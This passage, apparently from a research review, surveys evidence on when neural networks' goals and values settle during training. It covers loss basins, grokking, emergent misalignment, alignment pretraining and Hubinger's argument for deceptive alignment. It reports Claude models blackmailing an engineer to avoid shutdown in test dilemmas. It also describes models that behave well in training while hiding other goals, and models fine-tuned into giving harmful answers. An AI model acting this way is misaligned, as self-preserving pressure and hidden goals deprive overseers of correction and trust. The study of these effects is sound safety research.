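R_k(θ_λ) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + λ₂R_k(θ₂) + … + λ_N R_k(θ_N)

In other words, the mixture must score at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the copies' own scores. If we treat low reward as high loss, this means no barrier separates any two copies under any of the rewards.

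The language experiments used LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, already trained to follow instructions. For news summaries, one copy was rewarded for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Mixtures of the two met the condition, and offered trade-offs about as good as those of models trained separately for each compromise. Given an article about vigilantes in Malawi, the copy rewarded for completeness mentioned the mobs killing supposed vampires and the reactions of the United Nations and the US embassy. The copy rewarded for accuracy wrote only that vigilante violence had caused widespread panic and death. As the mixture shifted towards the accuracy copy, the summaries gradually lost these details.

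In the locomotion experiment, a simulated humanoid learned to walk with the reward

R = speed − α × (sum of squared actions)

A "risky" copy was trained with α = 0, so it was not penalised for violent movements, and a "cautious" copy was trained with α = 1. Mixtures of the two again beat the weighted average on both rewards, although a humanoid trained directly with α = 0.5 did slightly better than the mixtures.

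Unlike in the branching experiments, the copies here had different objectives, and they still stayed connected.

Connected copies of a model can behave in opposite ways. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and one copy is trained on the reward R₁ = −(w − 1)² and another on R₂ = −(w + 1)². The first finishes at w = 1 and the second at w = −1, so if the sign of w decides whether a character runs right or left, the copies run in opposite directions. On R₁ they score 0 and −4, an average of −2, while the mixture halfway between them, at w = 0, scores −1. The same is true for R₂, so there is no barrier under either reward. Rame and colleagues prove that, for rewards of this shape, some mixture of the copies is the best possible compromise.

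Strictly speaking, the two copies share a connected region, not a basin, because a basin needs low loss throughout and the second copy does badly on the first reward. The same may be true of the summarizers. But they do seem to share a region of good performance on fluency, which can be measured the same way for both. The mixtures' summaries stayed about as fluent as the originals, judged by how well other language models predicted the text.

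The evidence is weakest for objectives that conflict. The reward models in the assistant experiment all scored answers on whether they were adequate, and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. Mixing also worked well for an image generator trained on two measures of beauty. The researchers then added a reward for avoiding unsafe images. This reward tended to favour poor-quality pictures, and training directly on all three rewards worked better than mixing. The researchers expect fully opposed rewards to push the copies further apart and perhaps break the connection, but they did not report a barrier in such a case.

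The training was also short. The language models made one or two passes through their data and generated summaries of 16 to 32 tokens (words or parts of words). Training changed only their low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Doubling the training time did not break the connection, and neither did training every layer of an image captioner.

Most importantly, rewarding a model for something doesn't guarantee that the model adopts it as a goal. The CoinRun agents received a reward only for reaching the coin, but they learned to run right. A model rewarded for completeness might have learned only a habit of writing longer sentences. To find out, researchers would have to test the copies in situations where seeking completeness and writing at length lead to different choices.

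Later work on merging has found that copies can stay connected through more kinds of training. In *Self-Soupervision*, Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026) list training on different rewards among the few known cases of linear mode connectivity, and add another. They trained four copies of a pretrained image model on unlabelled pictures, each with a different method, then fine-tuned them all on the same labelled pictures. Of 64 mixtures, which included each copy on its own, the worst was always a single copy. Because all four copies finished with the same objective, this is evidence about different training histories, not different final objectives.

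### How much variety a basin contains

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) studies the question using ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. An ensemble beats its members only if they make different mistakes, so the gain from averaging roughly measures how varied they are.

The researchers compared independently trained networks, which end in different basins, with copies branched from one run after it had committed to a basin. They also tried to reproduce the independent networks inside a single basin by training each branched copy partly on the correct labels and partly to imitate the output of a network from another basin (distillation). The table gives accuracy in per cent for five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-100, and the last column is the difference between the previous two.

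| Ensemble | Average member | Ensemble | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate basins | 73.4 | 78.2 | 4.7 |
| One basin | 73.5 | 75.9 | 2.4 |
| One basin, with distillation | 75.3 | 77.6 | 2.2 |
| Separate basins, with distillation | 75.2 | 78.4 | 3.2 |

With distillation, the single-basin ensemble came within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary one. Lion and colleagues conclude that one basin contains enough variety to match an ensemble drawn from several basins, although ordinary training doesn't easily find that variety.

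The table gives a reason to doubt the stronger reading of that result. Distillation made the individual members of the single-basin ensemble about two points more accurate, but did not increase the gain from averaging them. The improvement therefore seems to come from better members rather than more varied ones. Lion and colleagues argue against this explanation because distillation barely improved the ensemble from separate basins. But the members of that ensemble also improved by nearly two points, and the gain from averaging them fell.

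Even without distillation, copies in one basin differed enough for averaging to help, though about half as much as averaging across separate basins. Measured directly, disagreement between the copies fell as they became better connected. Hepburn and colleagues likewise found that classifiers in the same basin share more of their mistakes. So a basin limits what a network does without fully determining it, at least when the network is labelling ordinary pictures.

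### A new algorithm after the training data are learned

The standard task for studying grokking, in which a network learns a general rule long after memorizing its training examples, is to add two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after dividing by 97. The network trains on half of the 9,409 possible sums. It soon answers all of those correctly, but it begins to get the other half right only much later.

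*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes grokking as a switch from a memorizing solution to a general one. Weight decay discourages the large weights that memorization requires, and the memorizing weights disappear once the network relies on the general solution. The weights can keep changing even when every training answer is right, because the training loss is still slightly above zero.

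Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, picture two overlapping regions of weights, one with low loss on the training sums and one with low loss on the held-out sums. The network first enters the part where loss is low only on the training sums, and later moves into the overlap. They also connected pairs of independently trained networks that had grokked, using curved paths on which the loss never exceeded 0.0015 and accuracy never fell below 99.85 per cent. They warn that connection by a curved path is not the same as linear mode connectivity.

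Grokking would be a direct test of the inference if someone measured the barrier between a network that had only memorized and the same network after it had grokked. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published figure for this, though several papers come near it:

- *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) measures barriers on straight lines, but between an original run and a run disturbed by a burst of weight decay. It takes both networks at the point where they first reach 95 per cent accuracy on the test sums, so both have already grokked.
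- *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) plots the loss along lines through checkpoints from before and after grokking. It rescales the directions of these lines, so they need not pass through both networks.
- Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe grokking as a move from a memorizing basin to a generalizing one. They rank basins by a coefficient that reflects how freely the weights near a solution can vary without affecting the loss. This coefficient gives no information about the loss on a line between two solutions.

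Either result would weaken the inference from early basin commitment to early settled goals. If no barrier separated the two networks, one basin would contain both a memorized table and a general rule for addition. If there were a barrier, the network would have changed basins after fitting its training data.

However, grokking does not show that the final algorithm is a matter of chance. Tian and colleagues prevented grokking by changing only which sums went into the training half. They always put a sum and its mirror image, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, in the same half, so the network never trained on the mirror image of a held-out sum. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, its accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low. As they separated more of the mirrored pairs, grokking gradually returned. If every run on the usual split eventually groks, the training setup settles in advance that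 the network will learn the general rule, even though the rule forms late.

### Emergent misalignment

A short period of fine-tuning can also change how a language model treats people. In the original experiment, summarized in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model to write code with security flaws without telling users. The model then gave dangerous advice and hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. A control model fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is closer to a change of goal than a shortcut for reading sentences is, because it affects choices in many kinds of situation. However, a model can tend to give harmful answers without pursuing any single outcome.

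The effect is less uniform than this example suggests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and more strongly in larger ones. The models learned the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90 per cent of task performance. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in response length. When the researchers controlled for length, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

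A very small change to the weights can make a model broadly misaligned. The forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes fine-tuning a 48-layer model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions. The researchers produced broad misalignment by altering a single layer. One method added a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, to the layer's activations. Another used a rank-1 adapter, which changes a table of weights using only one column and one row of new numbers.

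They also managed to train models that gave bad advice about medicine and nothing else. To do so, they penalized any departure from the original model's answers on other subjects. These narrow models gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The researchers then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency:** the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data, and did so with a smaller change to the model.
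- **Stability under noise:** when the researchers added noise to the learned change, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution.
- **Stability under further training:** when they removed the penalty and carried on training, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

The last result suggests that no barrier in the medical loss held the narrow models in place, at least along the path that training took. It doesn't show whether the loss rises on the straight line between the two solutions. A commenter under the post asked whether a barrier separates them, but no one in the thread answered.

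There also appears to be no published measurement of the loss barrier between a model before and after emergent misalignment. The efficiency test came close. The researchers scaled the learned change up and down while measuring the loss on the medical data, and scaling it from zero to full strength follows the straight line from the original model to the misaligned one. But they were looking for the scale with the lowest loss, and did not report whether the loss rose along the way. The small size of the change doesn't rule out a barrier, as Kwok and colleagues' results for fine-tuned language models showed. A barrier may well exist, as one did when Lubana and colleagues changed an image classifier's mechanism by fine-tuning at a high learning rate.

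*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* moved the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model in the direction in which training on insecure code would first push them. The model stopped refusing harmful requests after a short distance, but it kept its general knowledge about as far as it did in the direction of secure code. The choice of loss would therefore matter, because measuring only knowledge would have shown the model still in its basin after its safe behaviour had gone. These profiles start from a single model, so they do not measure barriers either.

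Some models trained with weaker versions of the penalty gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned change. A behavioural test of these models at normal strength would have missed a disposition that the weights already contained.

### Whether pretraining had already fixed the dispositions

A defender of early commitment can reply that pretraining on human writing had already given the model a general notion of harmful conduct, and that fine-tuning only brought out the misaligned behaviour rather than creating it. That would explain why such a small change is enough, and why the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. It would also fit Yang and Park's finding that much of what determines how a model later generalizes is in place before fine-tuning starts.

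Several results support this reply. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, looking for a solution that fitted the advice equally well but was less misaligned. They found none, although they can't tell whether the runs reached one minimum or several that behave alike. They could also partly predict which questions would receive harmful answers from the model's activations before fine-tuning, which explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in the later scores.

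Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict where misalignment would spread. They measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from those for the average fine-tuning prompt. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models without the harmful fine-tuning. The link for individual prompts is probably weaker, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and used the best layer in each model.

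But both studies show that the fine-tuning data matter. Zhang and colleagues found that scores on the same question varied with the narrow dataset used, and they point out that the scores would be nearly the same if the earlier model determined everything. When Li and colleagues rewrote fine-tuning examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping their content, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

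They also found that different datasets changed the model in different ways. For each fine-tuned model, they extracted the direction in its activations most associated with misaligned answers. Among the fine-tuned versions of one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, that model became more misaligned. If pretraining fixed a set of dispositions, the set must contain more than one kind of misalignment.

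So the reply supports the view that pretraining may largely settle how a model will generalize from a given set of examples, but not that it settles the model's goals. Betley and colleagues' two models shared their pretraining and came out with opposite dispositions because one was then trained on insecure code and the other on secure code. Even a developer who knew every disposition a pretrained model could end up with would need to know what it would be trained on next to predict which one the finished model would act on.

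## Evidence on when goals and values form, and whether they last

A direct way to test whether early goals last is to train a system towards one goal, then towards something else, and check how much of the first goal remains. Researchers have done this with maze agents and with the values that language models express. None of them measured basins, so their evidence about when goals form doesn't rely on inferences from weights.

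### Two goals in sequence

Brown and Young tried to use how they had trained their maze agents to predict what the agents would choose. Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid containing a goal object. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, every other step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the attempt ended after 200 steps. The objects came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which made 12 possible goals.

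The researchers trained one agent on each goal for three million steps. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy for another three million steps on a different red or black goal. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For their predictive model they trained 190 more, using mazes that could also contain a distractor (an object that earned no reward), for a total of 298. Every agent then took the test of 276 object pairs described earlier. To find out what an agent had come to value, Brown and Young averaged its scores over all the objects with a given colour or shape.

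Agents trained on a single goal generalized from some of the goal's features more than from others. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.

Values learned in the earlier stage persisted through later training. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither had earned it any reward for three million steps.

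When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the other feature of the new goal. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. It could already reach the new goal by seeking red things, so it had little left to learn. Some agents' rewards did not dip when the goal changed, because the new goal had a feature they were already pursuing. This resembles an effect in animals that psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

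Because of blocking, the order of the stages mattered when the goals shared a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less when the cross appeared in the later goal than in the earlier one. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common. They relate the persistence of early values to *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin et al., 2022), which found that early training data can have an outsized influence on what such agents learn.

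Each agent came from a single random seed, so the experiment can't estimate C(t), the share of the variation in final goals that a checkpoint accounts for. The task also changed between stages, so the experiment measures how well a goal resists new training rather than when training noise stops affecting that goal.

### A model with ten numbers

Brown and Young's predictive method, latent policy gradients, replaces an agent's 4.8 million weights with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The method describes an object by a list φ, which has a 1 for each colour or shape the object has and a 0 for the rest. The agent's value for the object is

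v = φ · Sw

where S is a table that sets how easily the agent learns to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects another. If the object is the only one in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

Simulated training adjusts w to increase

J = p + τ h(p), with h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The p in this formula stands for the reward. The term h(p) is largest when p is one half, so it holds the agent back from complete certainty, and τ sets its strength. The slope of J with respect to w is

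(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

Training therefore moves w only along the direction set by the goal's own features, Sᵀφ, and stops when v reaches 1/τ. The researchers' best fit for τ was 0.698, so training stops when v is about 1.43. At that value, the simulated agents reach the goal about 81 per cent of the time.

A simplified version shows where persistence and blocking come from. In it, all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, every value starts at zero, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1. Each stage then raises the values of the goal's colour and shape equally until they add up to 1.

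| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

One agent was trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses. After the earlier stage it values red at 0.5 and diamonds at 0.5, so it already values a red cross at 0.5. The later stage adds the missing 0.5, split equally between red and cross. Crosses end up at 0.25, half the value they would have had without the earlier training, and diamonds stay at 0.5.

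This simplified agent would value a red diamond at 1.25 and a red cross at 1. Given both, it would usually choose the diamond, which it was no longer rewarded for. Nothing in the later stage discourages this, because no diamonds appear there. Similarly, training left the answers of the two-weight network discussed earlier unchanged wherever the training data didn't test them. If the later mazes had contained red diamonds as distractors, the value of diamonds would have fallen, because Brown and Young's equations also move w away from a distractor's features, and move it further the more likely the agent is to go to the distractor.

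In the fitted model, an agent that starts from zero and is trained on a red cross puts about two thirds of the value on the shape and one third on the colour.

To check how much the training history matters, Brown and Young compared their model with one that simulates both stages at once, ignoring their order, and one that uses only the last stage. The loss measures how far predicted choices are from real ones, so lower is better. For the last column, the researchers fitted each model to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two.

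| Model | Loss, all agents | Preferred object predicted correctly | Loss, two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 87.7% | 0.185 |
| Ignoring order | 0.153 | 87.1% | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 77.3% | 0.264 |
| Uniform guess | 0.368 | – | 0.378 |

Leaving out the earlier goal lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points, while leaving out the order lowers it by less than one. The agents' preferences therefore depended considerably on all the goals they had trained on, but usually not much on which came first. The comparison may understate the effect of order, since order can't matter for an agent trained in a single stage and matters little when the goals share no features. Brown and Young also suspect that their model doesn't yet fully capture this effect.

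### Values at different points of pretraining

For a language model, the equivalent of an early goal would be a value picked up during pretraining. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose building values into the training text from the first token onward in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, a position paper without experiments. They would rewrite the text as the experiences of a single narrator who learns good values. They suspect that by the end of pretraining, "the window for deep, robust alignment may already have closed". Two groups have since run experiments varying when such material appears.

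Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. They added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, such as facing shutdown, to some of the training data. The AIs behaved well in one set of documents and badly in another. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

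The model chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time when documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1 per cent of its training text, compared with 45 per cent without those documents. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

Tice and colleagues tested timing by placing the good documents throughout training, only in the last 9 per cent, or only in the last 1 per cent. Before any fine-tuning, the late documents had changed the models more than documents spread throughout training, the opposite of what we would expect if early text had more influence. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Afterwards, the model that had seen the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for the model that had seen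 them only at the end, which had read about a tenth as many tokens of them. The researchers did only one run of each kind, so this small difference may be due to chance.

The documents about misaligned AIs are harder to interpret. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent when they were spread throughout training. But after fine-tuning, the model trained on them made misaligned choices less often than the model that had never seen them. When the researchers added the documents late in training, the increase survived fine-tuning. Here too, recent text had a more lasting influence than early text.

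Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that the best time to introduce them depends on how one tests the model. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, starting with text filtered to remove harmful content. They began adding safety material after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training. This material included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and, for some models, harmful text with a special marker inserted. They trained another model on the filtered text alone.

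With ordinary text generation, the models that started on the safety material after 20 or 60 per cent of training were the safest, and the model that never saw it was the least safe. Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which can weaken safe behaviour even though the problems are harmless. The models that had started after 20 per cent best kept their safe behaviour. But when they used the special marker to filter out risky continuations as the model wrote, introducing the safety material from the start of training usually worked best. It also made it easiest for a probe to separate safe from harmful text using the model's activations.

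So the model that most clearly distinguished safe from harmful text internally was not the one that behaved most safely in ordinary use. An estimate of when a model's values formed would therefore depend on whether it was based on the model's activations or its behaviour. Models that started on safety material earlier also saw more of it in total, but the amount alone can't explain why the middle starting points did best.

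OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, raises doubts about how deep such effects go. Between pretraining and reasoning training, the researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. They used documents about well-behaved AIs for one copy, documents about misaligned AIs for another, and none for a third. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers, but left out safety training so that it could not hide the documents' effects.

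On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On most tests in realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs did about as well as the copy trained on documents about well-behaved ones. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

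The models may therefore have learned from the documents how to answer a certain kind of question about AIs more than how to act. OpenAI inserted the documents at only one point in training, and the researchers mention that inserting them earlier in pretraining might have a more durable effect. Tice and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that, but they come from much smaller models that had no reasoning training.

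### The start of fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked values through the later stages of training. They used pretrained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. At regular checkpoints, they asked each model 550 questions, five times each, on 11 contested topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic. The researchers treated the average stance on a topic as the model's value.

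Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points when it trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. When it trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Each shift matched the dataset's own leaning. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3 per cent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had meant to teach a view on immigration.

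The shift towards neutrality was essentially complete 9 per cent of the way through fine-tuning. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000, so this was roughly the first they could examine, and the change may have come even sooner. One likely reason the change came early is that the new data differ most from the model's own answers at the beginning of a stage. The learning rate also peaked after the first 3 per cent of steps and then declined.

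A value that forms this early in fine-tuning still forms very late in overall training. In Tice and colleagues' models, supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens, after earlier stages that used 550 billion. A change 9 per cent of the way through fine-tuning would therefore come after more than 99 per cent of the model's training text. An image classifier has only one training stage and commits to a basin in the first few per cent of it, so the timing of that commitment is a poor guide to when a language model's values settle. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that the start of each stage is a better place to look.

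After fine-tuning, the researchers applied three common methods of preference training, PPO, DPO and SimPO, which learn from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. They found little or no change in values with two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They attribute this to the data, because the two answers in a pair usually differ in style or length but take much the same stance.

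"Little or no change" fairly describes the results on abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points with UltraFeedback. It less fairly describes those on climate action, where support rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, though both shifts are smaller than the 38 points from fine-tuning.

The researchers then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The results depended on the method:

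- With DPO, the small Llama model's support for immigration rose by 53 points when the supportive answers were marked as better. When the opposing answers were marked as better, the model moved towards opposition, but opposition did not become its main stance.
- With SimPO, support rose by 15 points when the supportive answers were marked as better.
- With PPO, support moved by no more than 2 points in either case.

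PPO penalizes departures from the fine-tuned model, and values shifted more when Bhatia and colleagues weakened this penalty. The penalty therefore partly explains why values appear to last through preference training. The comparison between methods is also uneven, because DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two.

A stance on immigration is very different from a goal that a system pursues, and a model could change its answers to such questions without acting differently. But Bhatia and colleagues mention a 2026 forum post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, which reports a similar pattern for safety in Google's models.

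### What later training wears away

If preference data don't change a value because they are unrelated to it, training on related data should do more damage. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested this in *Helpfulness Hurts*, using compassion towards animals as the value. They started with a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights that had received extra training on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 programming examples. Another language model then scored the copies' answers to questions in which animals' interests were at stake.

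| Training after the compassion texts | Compassion score, English questions |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on programming | 65.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on programming | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 15.4% |

In one question, a farmer asks how to manage several hundred wild horses that are damaging the pasture. The copy fine-tuned on helpfulness explained how to cull them and what it would cost. The copy fine-tuned on programming also recommended culling, but it raised the ethical problem and described fertility control and rehoming as alternatives.

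Supervised fine-tuning on programming examples did not significantly change the compassion score, which was 65.2 per cent afterwards compared with 60.2 originally. Reinforcement learning on programming halved the score with only 1,500 examples. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training reduces compassion more than programming training does because it draws on the same internal representations as moral judgement, but they did not look inside the models. The helpfulness and programming versions of reinforcement learning also used different reward models, which may explain part of the gap between them.

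The copy fine-tuned on helpfulness may also have become worse in general. On control questions, it scored 22 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the original and 78 per cent for the copy fine-tuned on programming. A broader test of moral reasoning gave inconsistent results. On the same English questions, the programming copy scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness copy in one run and 2.8 points higher in another. All the copies had been trained on the compassion texts, so the scores also can't show how much of the original compassion came from those texts and how much from Llama's ordinary pretraining.

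Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from later training. Before fine-tuning models to be aligned, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained them on documents discussing a model specification, which is a developer's description of how its model should behave. Models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about. The earlier training therefore influenced the models' final values without settling them before fine-tuning.

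In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for alignment training that carries over to new situations. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Claude had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in very similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the answers used for training were more likely to discuss the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

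A much smaller dataset, of 3 million tokens, did equally well. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude never faces the dilemma itself. The model trained on it also did better on a broad automated audit than the models trained on dilemmas resembling the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have), the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

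Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues report that these gains lasted through later reinforcement learning and that alignment kept improving during it.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that the effects of such documents mostly faded. One difference is that Anthropic's documents described Claude's intended character as well as telling stories about other AIs. Later training may matter just as much, since Anthropic's usual reinforcement learning includes tasks that reward harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's experiment deliberately had no safety training. If this explains the difference, early values last better when later training rewards behaviour that fits them.

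Old dispositions can also last because later training doesn't cover the situations in which they appear. Most of the alignment training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations, without the tools that an AI agent uses to act. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar agentic situations the models relied on what pretraining had taught them about how AIs behave, much as Brown and Young's agents kept their preference for diamonds through a training stage that contained none. Adding descriptions of tools to the harmlessness training substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

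A good test result doesn't rule out such gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate on that test fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when they gave the AI in one of their fictional dilemmas a name other than Claude.

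## What arguments about deceptive alignment need from path dependence

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger argued that ordinary training would tend to produce deceptively aligned models. He didn't know how path dependent training is, so he made the argument twice, once assuming high path dependence and once assuming low, and reached the same conclusion both times. Early commitment to a loss basin might support the high path dependence version, depending on which steps of the argument require something to be settled early.

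### Three models with the same training results

Hubinger assumes that developers train the model in situations so varied that it can't do well without fully understanding what they want. In CoinRun, they would keep moving the coin until running right stopped working. He describes three kinds of model that would still do equally well:

- **Internally aligned:** the developers' objective is the model's own goal.
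- **Corrigibly aligned:** the model's goal is to do whatever the developers want, and it uses its knowledge of the world to find out what that is. Hubinger calls the link from the goal to this knowledge a pointer.
- **Deceptively aligned:** the model has some other goal, and behaves well in training to serve it.

These match the three readers of the Bible in Shlegeris's analogy. A pointer can be slightly wrong. For example, a duckling takes the first thing it sees for its mother. If the first thing it sees is a person, learning more about the world won't correct the mistake, because "the first thing I saw" still picks out the person.

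### If the path matters

With high path dependence, the outcome turns on what the model learns first:

1. Early in training, the model picks up proxies, such as running right, along with some knowledge of the world.
2. The proxies and the knowledge improve together. Each brings diminishing returns, so perfecting one while neglecting the other would be a slow way to lower the loss.
3. At some point the model understands that it is in training and what the training rewards. This is called situational awareness.
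4. If its proxies are already perfect by then, the model is internally aligned and stays so, because no change would improve its results.
5. If they aren't, the model knows more about the objective than its proxies make use of. Gradient descent can close this gap by replacing the proxies with a pointer, which makes the model corrigibly aligned. It can also turn the proxies into long-term goals. A model that wants gold coins for ever has a reason to behave well now and collect the coins later.
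6. Once the model is deceptively aligned, its results no longer depend on what its goal is, so training stops correcting the goal.

Hubinger considers perfect proxies at step 4 very unlikely when the objective is complex. He argues that a rough proxy is easy to find and that most of the early gains come from understanding the world. As evidence, he notes that developers use far more computing power on pretraining, which mostly teaches a model about the world, than on fine-tuning. A questioner replied that this might only show that learning the objective takes little computing power. Hubinger agreed that the figures don't show which comes first, perfect proxies or an understanding of training.

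At step 5, he expects training to favor long-term goals over a pointer, because dropping a time limit from an existing goal is one simple change that immediately gives the best results the model's knowledge allows. A pointer needs another correction each time a new situation exposes a mistake in it.

### If simplicity decides

With low path dependence, similar training runs converge on essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data. Hubinger divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for finding good actions, and an objective. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned models all need the first two parts, so they differ in how much information the objective takes up. An internally aligned model has to store everything the developers want, and a corrigibly aligned one has to store a correct pointer to what they want. A deceptively aligned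 model can store any simple long-term goal and work out the rest as it runs.

Suppose each extra bit of description halves the probability of a solution. If the simplest aligned objective is 10 bits longer than the simplest deceptive one, the deceptive solution is about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as likely. Hubinger doesn't know the real gap. He thinks developers could perhaps close a 10-bit gap with modest changes, whereas a 10,000-bit gap might require a fundamentally different way of training.

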